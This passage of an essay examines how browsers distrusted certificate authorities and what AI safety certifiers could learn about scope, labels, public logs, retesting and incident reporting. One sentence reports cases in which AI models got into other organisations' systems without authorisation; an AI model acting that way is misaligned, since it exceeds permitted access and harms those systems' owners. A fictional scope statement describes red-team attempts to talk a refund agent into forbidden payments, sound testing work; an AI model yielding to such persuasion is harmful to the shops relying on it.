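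Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a simpler timetable. In April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would reject almost everything else from Symantec's old systems. When Google published the plan, Symantec had already decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA. According to Google's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, the last step reached a small percentage of Chrome's users first and the rest over several weeks.

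### Entrust, 2024

According to Entrust (2024), a typographical error in a policy document made 6,008 certificates count as wrongly issued, although they met the industry's baseline rules. Mozilla (2024) called Entrust's incidents that year "relatively minor initially".

Worse, Entrust then chose to keep issuing certificates that it knew broke the rules, and it was slow to revoke them. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) records that by 1 May Entrust had revoked only 55 percent of one group of 26,668 certificates. In 2020, after similar trouble, Entrust had promised to plan for revocation within the deadlines and to encourage customers to automate replacing certificates.

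In May 2024 Mozilla asked Entrust for a full report by 7 June, with causes, dates and measurable commitments. Entrust delivered it on that date. One commenter on the mailing list numbered seven promises from 2020 and found several of them repeated, nearly unchanged, in the new report. The report also listed a "cross-functional change control board" as already established, which the same commenter said amounted to "we made a list of some people".

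Google announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla followed on 31 July. Wilson (2024) explained in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had already broken. Chrome would reject certificates issued after 11 November, and Firefox would reject those issued after 30 November.

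Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) replied that the company had misinterpreted the rules and that its attempts to fix this had caused further "non-security related" errors. Entrust kept part of the business by agreeing with SSL.com, another CA, that Entrust's staff would vet applicants while SSL.com checked their domains and issued the certificates. Mozilla supported the arrangement because SSL.com would be responsible for any faults. Some website visitors may therefore still depend on Entrust's work under another company's name.

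### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would not accept certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, or Netlock, a Hungarian CA. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons as Google gave for Entrust, and mentions no attack.

Chunghwa replied that its certificates were still legally valid, technically sound and certified under WebTrust and ISO standards, according to DIGITIMES. All of that may well be true, but a WebTrust auditor reports on a CA's controls over a stated period, while Google was judging whether the company kept its promises after something went wrong. Chunghwa was inviting its customers to treat the audit as evidence that it had kept those promises, which the auditor had not assessed.

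As DIGITIMES pointed out, Mozilla had limited only one old Chunghwa root, from 2004, and had not distrusted the company. Some reports misread the sanctions as well, suggesting that Firefox had also dropped Chunghwa.

### Conduct counted for more than attacks

| CA | Main offence | Sanction | From | New certificates rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom | Backdating, a hidden takeover, misleading the browser makers | New certificates rejected, old ones phased out | GitHub's report, 17 August 2016 | 21 October 2016 |
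| Symantec | Poor supervision of partners, after unauthorised test certificates | All certificates from its old systems phased out by October 2018 | Public post, 19 January 2017 | 1 December 2017 |
| Entrust | Late revocation and broken promises | New certificates rejected, old ones left alone | Mozilla's request, May 2024 | 11 November 2024 (Chrome), 30 November (Firefox) |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Repeated breaches and unmet promises | New certificates rejected by Chrome, old ones left alone | Google's announcement, 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 |

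The times are only roughly comparable, because Google had been watching Chunghwa and Netlock for at least a year before it announced anything. None of these companies lost browsers' trust because an intruder had stolen its keys. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust* lists 14 cases from 2011 to 2024 and labels only DigiNotar's as a security breach. The list is uneven and includes some mild sanctions, but its overall pattern seems right.

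The usual justification for letting a CA lose its business over a typing error is that a browser maker cannot see how the company works internally, so it has to judge how the CA would handle a disaster from how it handles small mistakes. A CA that needs months to replace certificates with a harmless fault would probably need months to replace dangerous ones. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) adds that the rules contain no exception for breaches that don't affect security, and that CAs accepted the rules when they joined.

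This argument is sensible, but good paperwork is imperfect evidence that a CA's keys are safe. eMudhra's public record in 2025 showed only minor lapses, and nobody inferred from them that its private keys were easy to guess. Sanctions based on incident reports could also lead CAs to report less. Google presumably stresses candour to prevent this. Website certificates are also public, so an outsider might find a fault that a CA hides.

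### How the cut-off date spares visitors

Browsers withdrew all trust from the certificate authority (CA) DigiNotar at once in 2011. Ayer describes milder sanctions that Google and Mozilla tried over the next few years. In 2013 Google stopped recognising extended validation (EV) certificates from the Turkish CA TURKTRUST. Google and Mozilla also restricted ANSSI, a French government CA, to domains such as those ending in .fr. In 2015 they rejected new certificates from the Chinese CA CNNIC but kept accepting existing ones.

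Rejecting only certificates issued after a cut-off date has become the usual sanction because it does the least harm to visitors. If a browser suddenly rejects every certificate from a large certificate authority, people see warnings on thousands of honest sites. Google argued in 2017 that this teaches people to ignore warnings, and Schechter and colleagues found that many ignore them anyway. With a cut-off date, a site can keep its certificate until it expires and then buy the next one elsewhere, so its visitors need not notice any change. The Register (2016) reports that Mozilla gave this reason for rejecting only WoSign's new certificates.

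A browser can apply a cut-off date only if it knows when the CA issued a certificate, and the CA writes that date itself. For CNNIC, browser makers avoided this problem by building in a list of its couple of thousand existing certificates. WoSign had more than 100,000, too many to list, and had already lied about dates. Chrome therefore accepted its old certificates only if they met Chrome's rules on public logging or belonged to a limited set of known customers' domains. Ristic (2017) found that this did not work reliably, and many sites with WoSign and StartCom certificates had trouble. Chrome now uses the timestamp from the public logs, which a CA cannot backdate.

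For Entrust, Firefox still relied on the start date that the certificate authority (CA) itself writes in each certificate. *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* (Ayer, 2024) calls the security value of such a cut-off "virtually nonexistent", because a dishonest CA can backdate its certificates. The cut-off's purpose is to phase out a CA that isn't immediately dangerous without breaking websites. Certificates could last at most 398 days at the time, so all Entrust certificates dated before the cut-off would expire by 2 January 2026, and Mozilla could then remove Entrust's roots. Ayer would have preferred Firefox to reject any Entrust certificate that expired after that day, since a CA would then gain nothing by backdating the start date.

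Ayer also found that many other programs copy Mozilla's list of trusted roots without the cut-off dates. Most of these programs would keep accepting every Entrust certificate, new or old, and some would reject them all. Copying the list this way loses the scope of Mozilla's decision, much as turning an audit report into a badge loses the scope of the audit.

### Power, size and cost

The CA/Browser Forum writes rules but does not decide which CAs stay trusted. DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, told customers that this is up to the companies whose software uses the certificates, mostly large browser makers and "especially Google Chrome". DIGITIMES cites an estimate that Chrome had more than 66 percent of the world browser market in 2025. Edge and Safari still accepted Chunghwa's certificates, but this hardly helped Chunghwa, because few sites can tolerate showing a warning to most of their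 visitors. Google also runs its own CA, so it judges its competitors through its root program.

Google and Mozilla can defend the process as open. Google expects a certificate authority (CA) to go through public discussion before Chrome includes it, and to publish reports of its incidents afterwards. Mozilla let Symantec propose its own remedy because it had given WoSign the same chance (Markham, 2017). This openness lets outsiders check the evidence, but it doesn't give the CA an independent judge.

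A better defence of the browser makers' power is that somebody has to act for a website's visitors, and at present only the browser makers can. The website chooses and pays the CA, but its visitors bear much of the risk, so the market seems to protect them poorly. This defence came up on Mozilla's list when people complained that Entrust charged extra for automated replacement. One participant thought the market, not Mozilla, should punish Entrust for its prices. Mike Shaver replied that a CA's main responsibility is "to the web's users, not to its customers".

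Size plainly protects a CA for a while. Mozilla had suggested late 2017 for the first removal of Symantec's old certificates, and Google settled on April 2018. WoSign's customers had far less time. The comparison is not entirely fair, since WoSign had deceived the browser makers and Symantec was mostly negligent. Symantec's size gave it enough time to find a buyer but did not save it in the end. Meanwhile, website visitors kept relying on certificates that Google no longer trusted.

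Much of the harm from withdrawing trust falls on websites that did nothing wrong. A former StartCom customer complained to Google in 2017 that the sanction had broken the customer's sites, and that other CAs charged more than ten times as much. The customer also doubted that a single Symantec certificate would ever harm anyone. Another participant answered that "life is not always fair" and that site owners should blame their CA, which is true but doesn't help them much. Sites can also face extra work before a browser announces its decision. Taiwan's government knew in advance that Chrome might act and began giving its websites second certificates in March 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Government had Proactively Deploys Dual Certificate Mechanism*.

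Chunghwa reduced the disruption by reissuing its customers' certificates, for up to a year, days before the cut-off, according to Jing and Chen (2025) in *CHT completes Google certificate renewal, aims to restore trust list by 2Q26*. The rule allowed this, and it shows how much a CA can do to limit the disruption from a cut-off date when it has time to prepare.

### Who could refuse an AI certificate

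Several kinds of organisation could refuse certificates from a bad AI certifier, but nobody is in quite the same position as a browser maker, because no program checks an AI certificate each time somebody uses the system.

Cloud marketplaces come closest to browsers in speed. These are online shops, such as those run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, where companies buy software to run on rented servers. Within a day, a marketplace could stop listing products that rely on a discredited certifier, or keep the products and remove the badge. Existing customers' contracts could stay in place, so the change would work much like a cut-off date. If an agent runs on the marketplace's own servers, the operator could automatically check the running version against the one on the certificate. But the operator would see little of how the agent behaves with customers, and nothing of an agent that runs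 elsewhere. The operator also earns money from each sale and may sell its own AI.

An insurer that doesn't believe a vendor's certificate can refuse to cover the vendor or charge it more, though it would normally have to wait until the policy came up for renewal, often a year. Unlike browser makers, it would see how much money certified products lose people. It would eventually notice a certifier whose clients kept making claims, unless the harm was rare or nobody claimed for it. The insurer also needs to be independent of the certifier, but AIUC is both insurer and certifier.

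Public purchasers can decline to count a certificate as evidence when they compare bids, but this takes effect only at the next tender, and some government contracts run for years. A large purchaser could ask for the full audit report, run its own trial and require the supplier to report incidents, so it might learn more about a particular system than anyone else on this list. It would know little about the certifier's other clients. Procurement law also tends to require equal treatment of equivalent certificates, so an official rejecting one certifier would need documented reasons.

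Accreditation bodies are the closest in form to a browser's root program because they already judge certifiers. They can suspend, withdraw or narrow a certifier's accreditation. Their assessors read the certifier's files and watch its auditors at work, which is more than Google can do at a CA. But routine assessments can be up to two years apart, and a contested withdrawal could take months. The assessors examine the certifier's work, not the AI system. A certifier that loses its accreditation can often keep selling certificates to buyers who don't ask whether it is accredited.

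The European Commission has legal authority over a narrow group of certifiers, the notified bodies that member states designate to assess some high-risk systems under the AI Act. If the Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate and ask the member state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. The Act also allows a graded sanction. After a withdrawal, properly issued certificates can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

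The Commission can demand documents, so it could learn a good deal once it began investigating, though the procedure is likely to take months. For most of the Act's listed uses, however, providers assess themselves, so there is no certifier to remove. The Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market, but that punishes the developer, not whoever vouched for the model. The procedure does not cover private certificates such as those for AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001.

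A combination of these would probably work better than any one alone. A marketplace could accept certificates only from accredited certifiers that publish their mistakes, and drop a certifier soon after its accreditation body does. The published mistakes matter most. Mozilla caught WoSign because anyone could inspect the dates on its certificates, and it could hold Entrust to its promises because Entrust had made them in public. Without such a record, an AI marketplace could still refuse certificates, but it would have to act on rumours or wait for a scandal.

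Removing bad certifiers would not have helped the hospital with the note-taking tool, because all three documents in its folder were genuine and competently prepared. The phishers who imitated WhatsApp in August 2026 likewise had valid certificates from CAs in good standing. Distrusting those CAs would have broken many honest websites, and the phishers would have gone to another CA. Visitors who take a valid certificate as a promise of honesty need the browser to show them something different.

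## Ways of showing a certificate that make its limits visible

A badge has room for only a symbol and a few words, so it leaves out most of the certificate's scope. A full audit report can describe the scope in full, but few people open it. Designers of browsers and household device labels have tried several compromises, and AI certifiers could borrow most of them.

### No badge, and a warning when something is wrong

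Since dropping the padlock, Chrome has given encrypted pages no mark of approval and flagged only unencrypted ones. Chromium calls this "neutral, rather than positive, display". Removing the badge keeps people from reading too much into it, but some will take the lack of a warning as approval, as the readers of Internet Explorer's help file did.

This design needs a baseline that nearly every product meets. Suppose an office worker uses 20 AI products a week, and a program warns about any product without a current certificate. If 95 percent of products are certified, the worker sees about one warning a week and may look into it. If 5 percent are certified, the worker sees about 19, mostly about harmless products, and soon learns to click past them. AI is much closer to the second case. It also lacks a program that, like the browser, could check every product and issue the warning.

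However, a single organisation can create its own baseline. A bank could require staff to reach every AI tool through one login page that opens approved versions without a message and blocks everything else. Staff would have no badge to interpret, but someone at the bank would still have to read the certificates before approving a version.

### Naming the property

If a badge is unavoidable, its wording can at least be specific. "AI safety certified" could refer to almost anything, but a shop that reads "tested for wrongful refunds" can see what the certifier tested for.

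The evidence that better wording helps is mixed. None of the 14 browser designs that Thompson and colleagues tried significantly changed people's understanding of a login page. *Website Identity Notification* (2019) reports more encouraging results from a prototype with simple notices that distinguished websites with a verified identity from those without one. The notices could help people tell real sites from potentially fraudulent ones, but some participants distrusted the notices and wrongly believed they could judge a site by its appearance.

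These results conflict less than they seem to. Thompson and colleagues varied features that people had seen for years and had presumably learned to ignore, whereas a new notice attracts attention at first but may lose it after a month of daily use. The prototype is a reason to keep trying positive indicators, especially for professional buyers, who already look for this information. But it would not have exposed Ian Carroll's "Stripe, Inc", because that company's identity really was verified.

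The chosen words also have to mean the same thing to readers as to the certifier. Most people interviewed about the Swiss Digital Trust Label misunderstood "fair user interaction". Apple's privacy labels for apps have a similar problem. A study with 1,505 participants found that people had trouble with terms such as "diagnostics", "identifiers" and "track", according to a summary in the US National Science Foundation's research archive. In a survey of 2,500 broadband customers in the same archive, technical terms on a proposed label confused people until they read a brief explanation.

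### A short label with a longer page behind it

Researchers have studied layered labels mostly on internet-connected devices, such as cameras and thermostats. *Ask the Experts* (2020) questioned 22 privacy and security experts in three rounds about what buyers need to know, and interviewed 15 people who had bought such devices. The resulting label puts the facts the experts thought most important for conveying risk on the package, and the rest on a page that buyers reach through a link or QR code.

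In *Ask the Consumers*, Chen, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) tested how much information to print on the package. They divided 60 American device owners among three labels. The smallest had only a shield and a QR code, the middle one added a short list of facts, and the largest was the full front label from the earlier research. Participants then compared three devices that did the same job but differed in privacy and security.

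| | Shield and QR code | Short list | Full front label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted something on the label explained | 19 of 22 | 9 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Picked the device with the best data protection | 20 of 22 correctly said they couldn't tell | 16 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| Would buy the most protective device | 16 of 22 said they had too little information | 16 of 19 | 16 of 19 |

The printed facts clearly helped people compare devices. The first column is less informative than it looks, because nobody could have told the devices apart by a shield alone. The researchers didn't ask what people thought the shield guaranteed, so the study doesn't show whether people read too much into it.

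*Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?*, a larger survey of 518 device buyers, had similar results. Participants preferred the two fuller labels and used them correctly. Half of them first read an explanation of the mark and the QR code, which improved their understanding of the code's purpose but made them only slightly more likely to scan it. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by the Carnegie Mellon University group that ran the survey, reports that few participants scanned a code. Some found scanning inconvenient, and others worried that the code might be unsafe.

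This matters for over-reading, according to the article, because people who see only a mark may assume they know what it covers and so have no reason to scan the code and find out that they are wrong. The group has a stake in the argument because it designed one of the competing labels, but the scanning results support its view.

Manufacturers told the group that packages have little space and that printed facts go out of date. The second objection is a good one, and some companies imagined a software update that would switch on a sensor they had never disclosed. For an AI product that changes every month, the short label should show the version and an expiry date, and anything that changes faster should go on the page it links to.

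Too much detail could also obscure a certificate's limits. *A Lemon by Any Other Label*, a survey of device labels, found little research on what makes a label effective and advised designers to limit complexity. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues had 1,371 people judge label entries one at a time. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the sale and sharing of data, cloud storage and control over access most affected willingness to buy. A certifier could run a similar survey to choose the three or four facts for an AI badge.

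### Device labels in Singapore, the United States and the European Union

Singapore has had a four-level cybersecurity label for connected devices since 2020. The lower two levels rest largely on the manufacturer's own declaration. The third adds a laboratory's analysis of the software, and the fourth adds attempts to break in. The number thus shows shoppers roughly how thorough the check was, which a plain pass mark can't do. Shoppers could still take level 4 to mean the device has no remaining flaws.

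The American equivalent, the US Cyber Trust Mark, is not yet on any product. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the rules in its *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The label combines a shield with a QR code that links to a public registry, which makes it close to the smallest label in the studies. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC hopes to have labels on products in 2027. The security requirements, tests and registry were still unsettled.

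The mark covers the device and the app or online service needed to run it, but few shoppers would guess that it excludes other companies' components that the manufacturer doesn't control. If a camera works with another company's voice assistant, the certificate may not cover the assistant.

The EU has no separate security label for shoppers. Since August 2025 the CE marking on many internet-connected wireless devices has also covered cybersecurity requirements, but it looks the same as before, so a shopper comparing an old device with a new one can't see that the mark now covers more.

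### Stating what nobody checked

The industry's guidelines for extended validation (EV) certificates clearly explain what the certificates don't cover, but website visitors never see the guidelines. Carleton University's *Alternative Certificate Interface* (2017) describes an attempt to show a certificate's limits on screen. Browsers normally left a blank where a domain-validated certificate has no address for the organisation. The researchers filled the blank with "no location information is available" and interviewed 19 people about websites shown with this design.

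Most participants commented on the missing address, and the wording was one reason they became wary of such certificates. Two people who saw a greyed-out lock thought a step was missing and verification was incomplete, which is close to the truth. However, none of the 19 noticed the new display until an interviewer pointed it out. The study suggests that people already looking at a certificate can understand a stated gap, but it gives no reason to think that stating the gap will get them to look.

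The wording was specific and appeared where the missing information would have been. A sentence such as "This certificate does not guarantee safety" at the foot of an AI certificate has neither advantage. A Spanish shop could act on a note next to the list of tested languages that said "We did not test this agent in Spanish".

Vendors have a commercial reason to resist such lines. According to Communications of the ACM, buyers in an experiment would pay more for a device whose label showed good practices, but preferred a device with no information to one whose label showed bad practices. A vendor that publishes its gaps could lose a sale to a competitor that publishes nothing. The Carnegie Mellon group concludes that device labels should be mandatory.

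### A link to a live record

A badge that links to the certifier's register can show readers the current version, the expiry date and any withdrawal. The Cyber Trust Mark's QR code would link to details such as how long the manufacturer promises security updates. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that manufacturers would have to renew certification every three years under the current proposal. The FCC may require more frequent checks for baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children.

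An AI agent's record would be out of date most of the time if it changed only when the certificate was renewed. The vendor would have to report each new version to the register, which should then list that version as "not yet assessed" until the certifier has reviewed it.

Someone also has to keep the register running. The Cyber Trust Mark's first lead administrator, UL, withdrew in December 2025, and in April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, an industry group, to replace it. Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, notes that the FCC is asking what should happen when an administrator withdraws or loses its authority. If an AI safety certifier closed and its register went offline, every badge it had issued would lead to an error page, and buyers could not tell which certificates were still valid when it closed.

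A fraudster can also copy a badge and link it to a fake register. A careful buyer should find the certifier's site independently and search for the product there. Few people will do this, given that people rarely scan codes or open Chrome's site-information panel. A live record is more useful to software, which can check it every time.

### How browsers enforce purpose, name and date

A browser checks a certificate's purpose by reading its "extended key usage" field, which lists the permitted uses. An intermediate certificate can also carry limits, so that a certificate authority can use it only for certain purposes or domains.

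These limits work only if the CA fills in the fields correctly. An intermediate certificate that lists no purposes isn't restricted to any particular purpose. If Chrome trusts a root that is also used for email, a mistake in issuing email certificates could produce one that works for websites. Chrome therefore requires CAs to issue website certificates from separate roots. It can then leave the email root out of its root store, so mistakes made under that root don't affect Chrome's users.

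To make this separation, DigiCert decided to keep two of its older roots, G2 and G3, for websites alone, though they had served several purposes. It set 15 May 2026 as the date for revoking intermediates that didn't fit that purpose, including some for email and software signing. It also had to revoke one intermediate that issued website certificates, because that intermediate lacked the field limiting it to them.

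Customers who did nothing by the deadline risked losing certificates that had worked well. The problem was worse for Java software, because Java checks whether a signing certificate is valid now, not whether it was valid when someone signed the software. Revoking an intermediate certificate therefore invalidates even old signatures. An AI certifier that enforced scope this strictly would sometimes shut down a useful product over a missing field, and would need to give customers time to replace it.

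### Machine-readable fields for an AI certificate

Companies have begun to sell something similar for AI agents. *DigiCert supports Nvidia Open Agent Safety Platform* (Gibson, 2026) describes DigiCert's "AI Passport", a signed credential that identifies an agent and its owner. "Visas" attached to it define which systems, data and actions the agent may use, and for how long. Nvidia's OpenShell, the program in which the agent runs, blocks everything by default and enforces the limits from outside the agent, so even a compromised agent shouldn't be able to lift them. This description comes from the vendors, and the products are new. The passport covers only identity and authority, so an agent with a valid one may still perform its tasks badly.

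A safety certificate could use the same technique for its scope. Suppose a certifier has examined an agent that handles refunds for online shops. The table shows which fields a shop's purchasing system could check before buying, and which another company's AI agent could check during a transaction.

| Field | Purchasing system | Another AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier's signature | Yes | Yes |
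| Vendor, product and version | Yes, against the order | Partly, if the refund agent proves it holds the certified key |
| Hash of the model | Only if the shop downloads the model | Only with evidence from the hardware |
| Hash of the instructions and settings | Only if the vendor supplies the file | Only with evidence from the hardware |
| Permitted tools and payment limit | Yes, against the planned set-up | Yes, for each action it is asked to take |
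| Permitted uses and languages | Yes, if a buyer enters the intended use | Partly |
| Expiry date and current status | Yes | Yes |

If the refund agent asks a bank's payment agent to send a customer £250, the payment agent first verifies the certifier's signature and the expiry date, then checks the register to see whether the certificate is still in force. Next, it sends the refund agent a new random number to sign. The signature proves that the refund agent holds the right private key, much as a web server proves that it holds its own. Finally, the payment agent compares the £250 with the certified limit of £100 and refuses the request. It should make these checks in ordinary program code. If it left them to a language model's judgement, a cleverly worded request might cause the model to allow an exception.

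The hashes are harder to check. A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, a buyer who asks for the hash has to trust the vendor's answer. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, can sign a measurement of the software it has loaded, which gives outsiders better evidence. Even with a matching hash, the agent may behave differently if the vendor has connected it to new tools or data.

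People can also misunderstand what trusted execution environments protect. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) used true-or-false questions to test what non-experts took from explanations of them. One statement in its smart-home scenario was that an improved AI would always recognise the user's voice, which is unrelated to keeping recordings private. Certifiers could test their own labels this way.

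### Properties that don't fit in a field

A program can confirm that an agent's payment limit is £100 because the limit is a number that another program can enforce. Fairness, honesty and good judgement can't be confirmed this way, but a certifier can record a test result for them, such as an error rate on 1,000 cases, and a purchasing system can reject any product above a chosen rate. This check doesn't show whether the cases resembled the buyer's own or whether the test measured the right thing.

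Some conditions also depend on what people do. A field might say that a medical note-taking tool is certified only for use where a doctor reviews each draft. Software can confirm that the doctor clicked "approve", but it can't detect whether the doctor read the note. The fields also can't list attacks nobody has thought of yet.

A purchasing system can make over-reading worse if it reduces all the fields to a green tick or records only whether a certificate exists, because the buyer can't see what was left unchecked. The system should show the unchecked items beside the checked ones and require someone to decide what to do about the unchecked ones.

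### A sample scope statement

The certifier, vendor and figures below are fictional. The left column would fit on one page, and its first line would also serve as the badge's text.

| Text of the statement | Why the line is there |
|---|---|
| **Refund Agent 4.2: tested for wrongful refunds in English text chat. Expires 28 February 2027.** | It names the version, the property and the date, and avoids the word "safe". |
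| **Status:** Search for certificate 0417 in Northmoor Assurance's public register. | A printed page can't show a withdrawal. Searching the register avoids a fake link. |
| **What we examined:** Larkspur Software Ltd's Refund Agent 4.2, with model hash 9f3c… and settings hash 27ab… | The legal name separates Larkspur from companies with similar names. The register holds the full hashes. |
| **Who paid:** Larkspur paid us. We did not help it prepare. | The reader can judge the certifier's independence. |
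| **Our question:** Can a customer persuade the agent to pay a refund that the shop's rules forbid? | An ordinary question is harder to stretch than a heading such as "security". |
| **Pass mark:** No more than 5 successes in 2,000 attempts, and no payment above £100. | A shop with expensive goods may want a stricter standard. |
| **What we did:** Four testers made 2,000 attempts from 10 to 21 August 2026. They could read the agent's instructions. | The effort and access show how hard the testers looked. |
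| **What we found:** Three attempts succeeded. The largest payment was £85. | The count is more useful than "passed". Even if real attacks resembled these, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4 percent. |
| **What we took on trust:** Larkspur told us that customers receive the same model and settings. | This is the weakest point in the evidence, so it shouldn't be in a footnote. |
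| **Permitted set-up:** The agent may look up orders, refund up to £100, and pass a customer to a member of staff. | Software can compare this list with the buyer's configuration. |
| **This certificate stops applying if** anyone changes the model or settings, adds a tool or raises the refund limit. | The buyer may make such a change without realising that it matters. |
| **We did not check** whether the agent refuses refunds that customers are owed, treats groups of customers equally, protects personal data, or works by voice or in other languages. | An agent that refused every refund would pass the test, so the first item matters most. |
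| **Do not conclude** that the agent is suitable for your shop, or that it resists attacks we did not try. | These are the two likeliest over-readings. |
| **Before you rely on this:** Ask Larkspur for the hashes of your version, and run the agent on 200 of your own past refund requests. | The trial covers part of what the certifier left out, including refunds the agent wrongly refuses. |

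## Rules that keep certifiers and their customers to the stated scope

Northmoor Assurance is fictional, and no rule makes a real certifier write such a plain statement. Even if one did, the vendor could ignore the statement and advertise its agent as "independently proven safe". Over the past 15 years, browser makers and certificate authorities (CAs) have developed good rules for catching careless certifiers. The more useful rules for misleading advertising come from ISO and consumer law.

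### Public logs

In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar created a certificate for Google's sites, and Google learned of it only weeks later. Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency (CT) so that nobody could use a widely trusted certificate in secret. A CT log is a public list of certificates. Its operator can add entries but can't remove any without leaving evidence.

*Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) describes how logs work with browsers. Anyone can submit a certificate to a log, but the certificate authority usually does. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a set time, typically a day. The website sends these timestamps to the browser along with the certificate. Chrome started requiring them for extended validation certificates in 2015 and for all certificates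 issued after April 2018. Apple did the same from October 2018.

The log computes a hash of each certificate, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and continues until only one hash remains, which it signs. Any change to an old entry would change that final hash. Because each step halves the number of hashes, an outsider needs only about 30 of them to check that a certificate is in a log of a billion. A similar check shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

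In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, which exposed Symantec's test certificates. Symantec first admitted to 23. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then reported a further 164 for other people's domains and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. The next year Facebook found two unexpected certificates for its own names. A hosting supplier had obtained them without telling Facebook's security team.

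A log is useful only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare runs Certificate Transparency logs but didn't notice the certificates until September 2025. Somebody also has to monitor the log operators. Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that Google and Apple relied on only five operators, and that browser makers had stopped trusting some logs after misbehaviour.

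A log of AI safety certificates could record each certificate's scope statement, version, dates and any withdrawal. It should also record when each assessment starts. Otherwise a vendor could fail with one certifier, pass with another and publish only the pass. Leading medical journals have similarly refused since 2005 to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register beforehand. A marketplace or a large buyer would have to refuse unlogged certificates, as Chrome does for website certificates, or only the most careful certifiers would take part.

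Google recognised the false certificate because it knew which ones it had ordered. An AI vendor also knows what its certificate should cover, but it won't complain about one that makes its product look better than it is. Rivals, researchers and journalists would have to check the log instead. They would probably catch advertisements that go beyond the certificate more often than faults in the testing.

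The main objection to a log is that it could reveal unreleased products or the attacks that worked. Website owners had a mild version of this problem when CT published the names of their internal servers. An AI log could avoid most of the harm by publishing the scope and leaving out the detailed findings. The scope has to be public, though, because if a developer says it has passed a review under a confidential framework, readers can only guess what the reviewers looked at. In a September letter on the website of ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, a coalition asked President Trump to release the government's framework for reviewing frontier AI (the most capable systems).

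### Short lifetimes and retests after changes

A certificate can be accurate on the day of issue and wrong a month later. Web certificates have been made to expire sooner to limit this problem. Their maximum lifetime was five years in 2012, and the CA/Browser Forum's schedule cuts it to 47 days in March 2029. If the facts change at a random point in a certificate's lifetime, the certificate stays wrong for half that lifetime on average. That was two and a half years under the 2012 limit and will be about 24 days under the 2029 limit.

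Website owners can cope with this because a program on the server automatically requests the new certificate, passes the domain check and installs the certificate. Renewal costs almost nothing, whereas testing an AI agent takes skilled people.

It is also better to retest an AI system when it changes than on a set date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. It also recommends periodic reviews of slow-changing areas such as governance, a special review after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of fast-changing parts. AIUC-1's retests are scheduled quarterly, so a vendor could change its agent the day after one.

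Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor changes its agent every month, a full test costs £40,000, and an automated rerun of earlier attacks costs £1,000. Twelve full tests would cost £480,000 a year, compared with £51,000 for one full test and 11 reruns. The cheaper plan would catch a change that reopened an old weakness but could miss a new one. A vendor might also train its agent to resist the known attacks, so the certifier would have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

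Besides adding cost, a strict rule could make products less safe. If every change ends the certificate, a vendor may put off an urgent repair until the next test. Suppliers to the American government have had this problem with FIPS 140, a certification for encryption software, because a repaired version can be more secure than the certified one but no longer certified. A certifier could allow urgent repairs for 30 days and list the new version publicly as "repaired, not yet tested".

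### Public incident reports

Outsiders seldom see how a certifier behaves after a mistake, but Mozilla could compare Entrust's promises in 2024 with those from 2020 because certificate authorities must publish reports on their mistakes.

Some AI developers already disclose incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and incidents at OpenAI and Meta. A certifier would instead report whether the certificate covered the failure and, if so, why the check missed it. If the failure was outside the scope, the certifier should say so publicly. Customers who have just read about an agent leaking personal data will pay attention to a notice that nobody tested it for leaks.

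The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident confidentially to a federal official. Congress and the president would get only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, so a buyer couldn't use it to find out whose auditors repeatedly miss problems.

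Vendors and certifiers would object that public reports help attackers and give lawyers evidence. Delaying publication until the vendor has fixed the fault would address the first objection. The second is harder to address, because a certifier that expects a lawsuit will write as little as possible. American law offers a possible model in aviation, where claimants can't use the official accident board's reports as evidence in suits for damages.

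### Accreditation and who pays

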